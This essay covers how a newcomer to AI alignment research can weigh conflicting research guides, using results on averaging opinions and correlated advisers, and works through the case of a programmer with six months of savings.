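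Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for revising judgment*, compared averaging a second opinion with one's own and choosing whichever seems better. The best strategy depends on how much the two people differ in accuracy, how easily one can tell who is more accurate, and how much their information overlaps. Averaging usually works better, but choosing is better when one person is much more accurate and it's easy to tell which. People in the experiments chose one of the two estimates close to half the time and averaged them only about a fifth of the time.

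A short calculation shows how large the difference has to be. Suppose two people make independent errors with no bias in either direction, and let *v* be the variance of the better person's errors and *mv* the variance of the other's. The average of their estimates has variance

> (*v* + *mv*)/4

which is less than *v* whenever *m* is less than 3. So even someone who knows for certain who is better should average, unless the worse person's error variance is more than three times as large.

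Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance is better still. When *m* is 3, the better estimate gets 75% of the weight, and the variance of the result is 0.75*v*, while both averaging and choosing give *v*. Suppose a newcomer guesses that they should read for 4 hours a week, a guide for people in their situation recommends 12, and the newcomer's guesses have three times the error variance of the adviser's. The newcomer should then read for about 10 hours a week.

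### Why ten guides may be worth two

Reading more guides helps less if the advisers make the same mistakes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this smaller number is often very low.

For *n* equally reliable guides whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the errors were independent. The effective number of independent guides is therefore

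> *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Number of guides | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Ten guides with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of such guides is worth more than 2.

Nobody knows *r* for research guides, but there are good reasons to expect it to be well above zero. Perez takes his main rule from Steinhardt, so a reader who finds that both recommend reducing uncertainty quickly has learned little more than from Steinhardt alone. The MAIA course has students describe research as exploration, hypothesis-testing and distillation, which is close to Nanda's division, and design fast experimental loops, which Perez also recommends. A guide written by one of those students in five years may well repeat both ideas. Guides also overlap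 because advisers with the same employer see many of the same successes, and those writing for the same readers correct the same mistakes.

Studies of language models have measured how misleading such agreement can be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate, independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of about 0.21 among ten models, but models still shared errors across families and prompt styles. Guides from different organisations may not be independent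 either.

People are bad at noticing this problem. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) found that people estimating the calories in food could be more confident in their less accurate judgements. The researchers think that people trust agreement even when the opinions aren't independent, and undervalue independent opinions that conflict. *The Illusion of Consensus* found that people were as confident in a conclusion from a single primary source as in one from several, even immediately after they had said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

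The conflict between the guides may be a good sign. Perez and Benson-Tilsen clearly didn't copy each other's advice, so a reader may learn more from those two than from five guides that all recommend short sprints.

The newcomer whose guesses have three times an adviser's error variance should give a single guide 75% of the weight. Four independent guides should get 92% between them, but four whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 should get only 83%, or about 21% each. Reading three more such guides after the first barely changes how much the newcomer should rely on advice as a whole, but it greatly reduces how much they should rely on any one guide.

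Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report that people give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This is a mistake if the opinions are independent, but nearly right if they are highly correlated. A few well-chosen guides may be enough. In the four studies of *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), averaging a small group's judgements worked at least as well as averaging the whole crowd's under a wide range of conditions.

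### Advice that can't be averaged

All of this assumes that the advisers are estimating the same number, as two people do when they guess when the Suez Canal opened. But Nanda's two-week sprints and Benson-Tilsen's inquiries of months or years may both be right, for different tasks. Their average might be a project of about a year, which is too long for someone who can test an idea overnight and may be too short for someone asking what values are.

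Many choices have no halfway point. A newcomer can't half resign from a job, and someone who relies on a mentor for half their decisions gets neither the mentor's consistency nor the independence that Benson-Tilsen wants. For these choices, the reader has to work out whose advice fits their circumstances. Averaging is useful afterwards, when the remaining advisers differ on amounts.

### A procedure for using a guide

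1. **Recover the conditions.** Write down the person, task, goal and date for which the advice seems to hold, using the adviser's own statements where possible.
2. **Discard what doesn't match.** A single mismatch can be enough. Advice that relies on a weekly meeting with a supervisor is of little use to someone who has no supervisor.
3. **Find out what failures the adviser has seen.** "Read less" means more from someone who has watched ten students get lost in the literature than from someone who simply dislikes reading. If the adviser is available, ask before describing your own plan. According to *What’s Accessible Is Expressible* (2026), advice does most for accuracy when advisers form their judgements independently, but people who ask for it sometimes spoil this by sharing their preliminary conclusions.
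4. **Prefer advice with a reason you can check.** Perez says to keep experiments under 16 hours so that the results are ready the next morning. A reader can easily see whether that applies to their own experiments.
5. **Test cheap, reversible advice before acting on costly, irreversible advice.** Trying a new way of running experiments costs a week or two, but a job may be gone for good.

A short trial of a new method can be surprisingly valuable. Suppose the method would be worth 10 to a reader over six months if it suits them and nothing if it doesn't, and that their present method is worth 5. If there's a 40% chance that the new method suits them, committing to it is worth only 4 on average. But if a two-week trial would show whether it suits them, they can then use the better method for the remaining 24 weeks. This plan is worth about 6.5 on average, even if they achieve nothing during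 the trial. If the trial gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the plan is still worth about 5.5.

This works only for advice that shows results quickly. A two-week trial says very little about whether someone should spend years on conceptual work.

### A programmer with six months of savings

A programmer who wants to begin empirical alignment research might have no mentor, enough savings for six months, and a job she hasn't yet left.

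Nanda's programme suits her best, because he wrote it for beginners and they can do much of it alone. The basics and the throwaway projects take at most about eight weeks, which leaves time for up to nine two-week sprints. If she wants to study language models without looking inside them, she can keep the sequence and replace the technical material. He advises leaning on a mentor, which she doesn't have but can try to find. A commenter on *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* points to training programmes besides MATS, including Pivotal and LASR Labs. Applying to one would take her a few evenings.

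Perez's advice fits her task better than her situation. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, he calls his tips "a reasonable default" and grants that researchers can succeed in different ways. She can use his sequence of methods, from chat messages to training, and his limit on how long experiments run. She should be more careful with his view on reading, because she has no one around her who has read the papers for her. She should also leave aside his habit of following his instincts. When his interviewer suggested that this might depend on good intuitions and not generalise to other people, Perez said "that's fair". The weight he gives to implementation speed may also lead her to overrate her abilities, since AI agents now do much of the coding that she's good at.

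Wentworth's guide is for people who have no mentor and want to set their own research agenda. She has no mentor, but she doesn't want to set her own agenda yet. His few months of preparation could use up half her savings. She can still use his question about which problems matter most and his reason for reading, and spend a few days before each larger project finding out what others have already tried. His career also shows a risk for her, because he waited about a year for his first grant and her money would last only half that long.

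Most of Benson-Tilsen's guide isn't for her, because the problems he has in mind aren't the ones she plans to study. But his warning against committing to more sacrifice than necessary fits her very well. He says to "always leave lines of retreat as much as feasible", so if she thinks it would take two months to find another programming job, she should start looking by the end of the fourth month unless she has found other income.

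Resigning is the only one of her steps that she can't easily undo, so she should learn the basics and do her first small projects before she resigns. At ten hours a week, a full-time month of basics takes about 16 weeks. That's slow, but it uses none of her savings, and if she dislikes the work, she may find out while she still has a salary.

A recent graduate working alone asked Nanda how long to spend choosing between research agendas before learning the basics of one. The programmer faces the same question. She could spend a few days on a project in each of two areas, then compare what she learned and decide which she wants to continue.

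Once she has discarded the advice that doesn't match her situation, most of the contradictions are gone. She no longer has to choose between sprints and years of dwelling on a question, and the disagreement about reading comes down to a few days per project. The remaining conflict is that Benson-Tilsen thinks most experiments on current models do almost nothing to solve alignment, and Perez disagrees. She can't resolve that by looking at her own situation. She can start with experiments because she can learn from them with few resources, but that doesn't show that Perez is right.

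### The case for following one mentor

It may be unrealistic to expect a novice to do any of this. They may misjudge which conditions matter and discard the advice they find uncomfortable. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* found that advice almost always helped people, but some used it substantially better than others, and these differences were linked to how well they could judge their own decisions. Novices may judge their own decisions poorly in a field where they have made few.

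A reader can follow everything in a guide, or judge each piece of advice and follow only what seems to fit. Someone who follows everything is right as often as the advice fits, and someone who judges each piece is right as often as their judgment is accurate. If following advice that doesn't fit and rejecting advice that does are equally harmful, judging each piece is better only when the reader's accuracy is higher than the share of advice that fits. A reader with 70% accuracy should follow the whole guide if 80% of it fits, but should pick and choose if only 40% does.

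Advice that works within one guide may also fail when combined with advice from another. Perez's collaborators can read little because they have a supervisor, and Benson-Tilsen's readers can defer little to others because they spend years on their own investigations. A novice who takes "read little" from one and "defer little" from the other might end up with no source of direction. Following a single mentor avoids such mixtures.

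These are good arguments for following a mentor who knows the student and notices their misunderstandings, but weaker ones for obeying a published guide, whose author never finds out what went wrong. A reader choosing one guide to follow must still check roughly whether it was written for circumstances like theirs. This is easier than judging research, because even a novice who can't tell whether a research direction is promising knows whether they have a supervisor, how long their experiments take and how much money they have.

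A novice with a suitable mentor should probably follow almost all of their advice for a few months, at least on how to do the work. A novice without one could do the same with the guide that best matches their situation. It helps to decide the length of the trial beforehand. Otherwise, if Yaniv and Kleinberger are right that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, a novice may be tempted to abandon a good mentor after one bad suggestion.

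### Deferring to advice about deference

Benson-Tilsen's advice to "defer as little as possible" seems to undermine itself, since anyone who follows it because he gave it is deferring to him. The problem is worse because, by his own account, he wrote the guide "without caveats and also without evidence or justification".

He is less absolute than his slogan. He calls deference normal and often necessary, and asks readers who absolutely must defer to do it gracefully. He also sees a version of the paradox when mentors recommend deferring to a particular person on a key question. He tells them not to, because this teaches the student to defer to somebody about it. A student who adopts his whole list on trust could also learn to defer.

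A reader can check whether Benson-Tilsen's warning applies to them without trusting him. In about an hour, they can write down the three or four beliefs that most influenced their choice of project, where each came from, and what would change their mind about it. If most are unexamined beliefs that came from one or two people, the warning applies. Otherwise, they can give it less weight.

Benson-Tilsen warns that people who want to question assumptions often choose the easiest one, for example by asking what alignment even means, and use it to avoid hearing what someone in the field is trying to teach them. The programmer could spend her six months that way. She would do better to take Perez's word about overnight experiments, where a mistake would lose her a day, and to question whether experiments on current models are worth doing, since that belief could shape years of her work.
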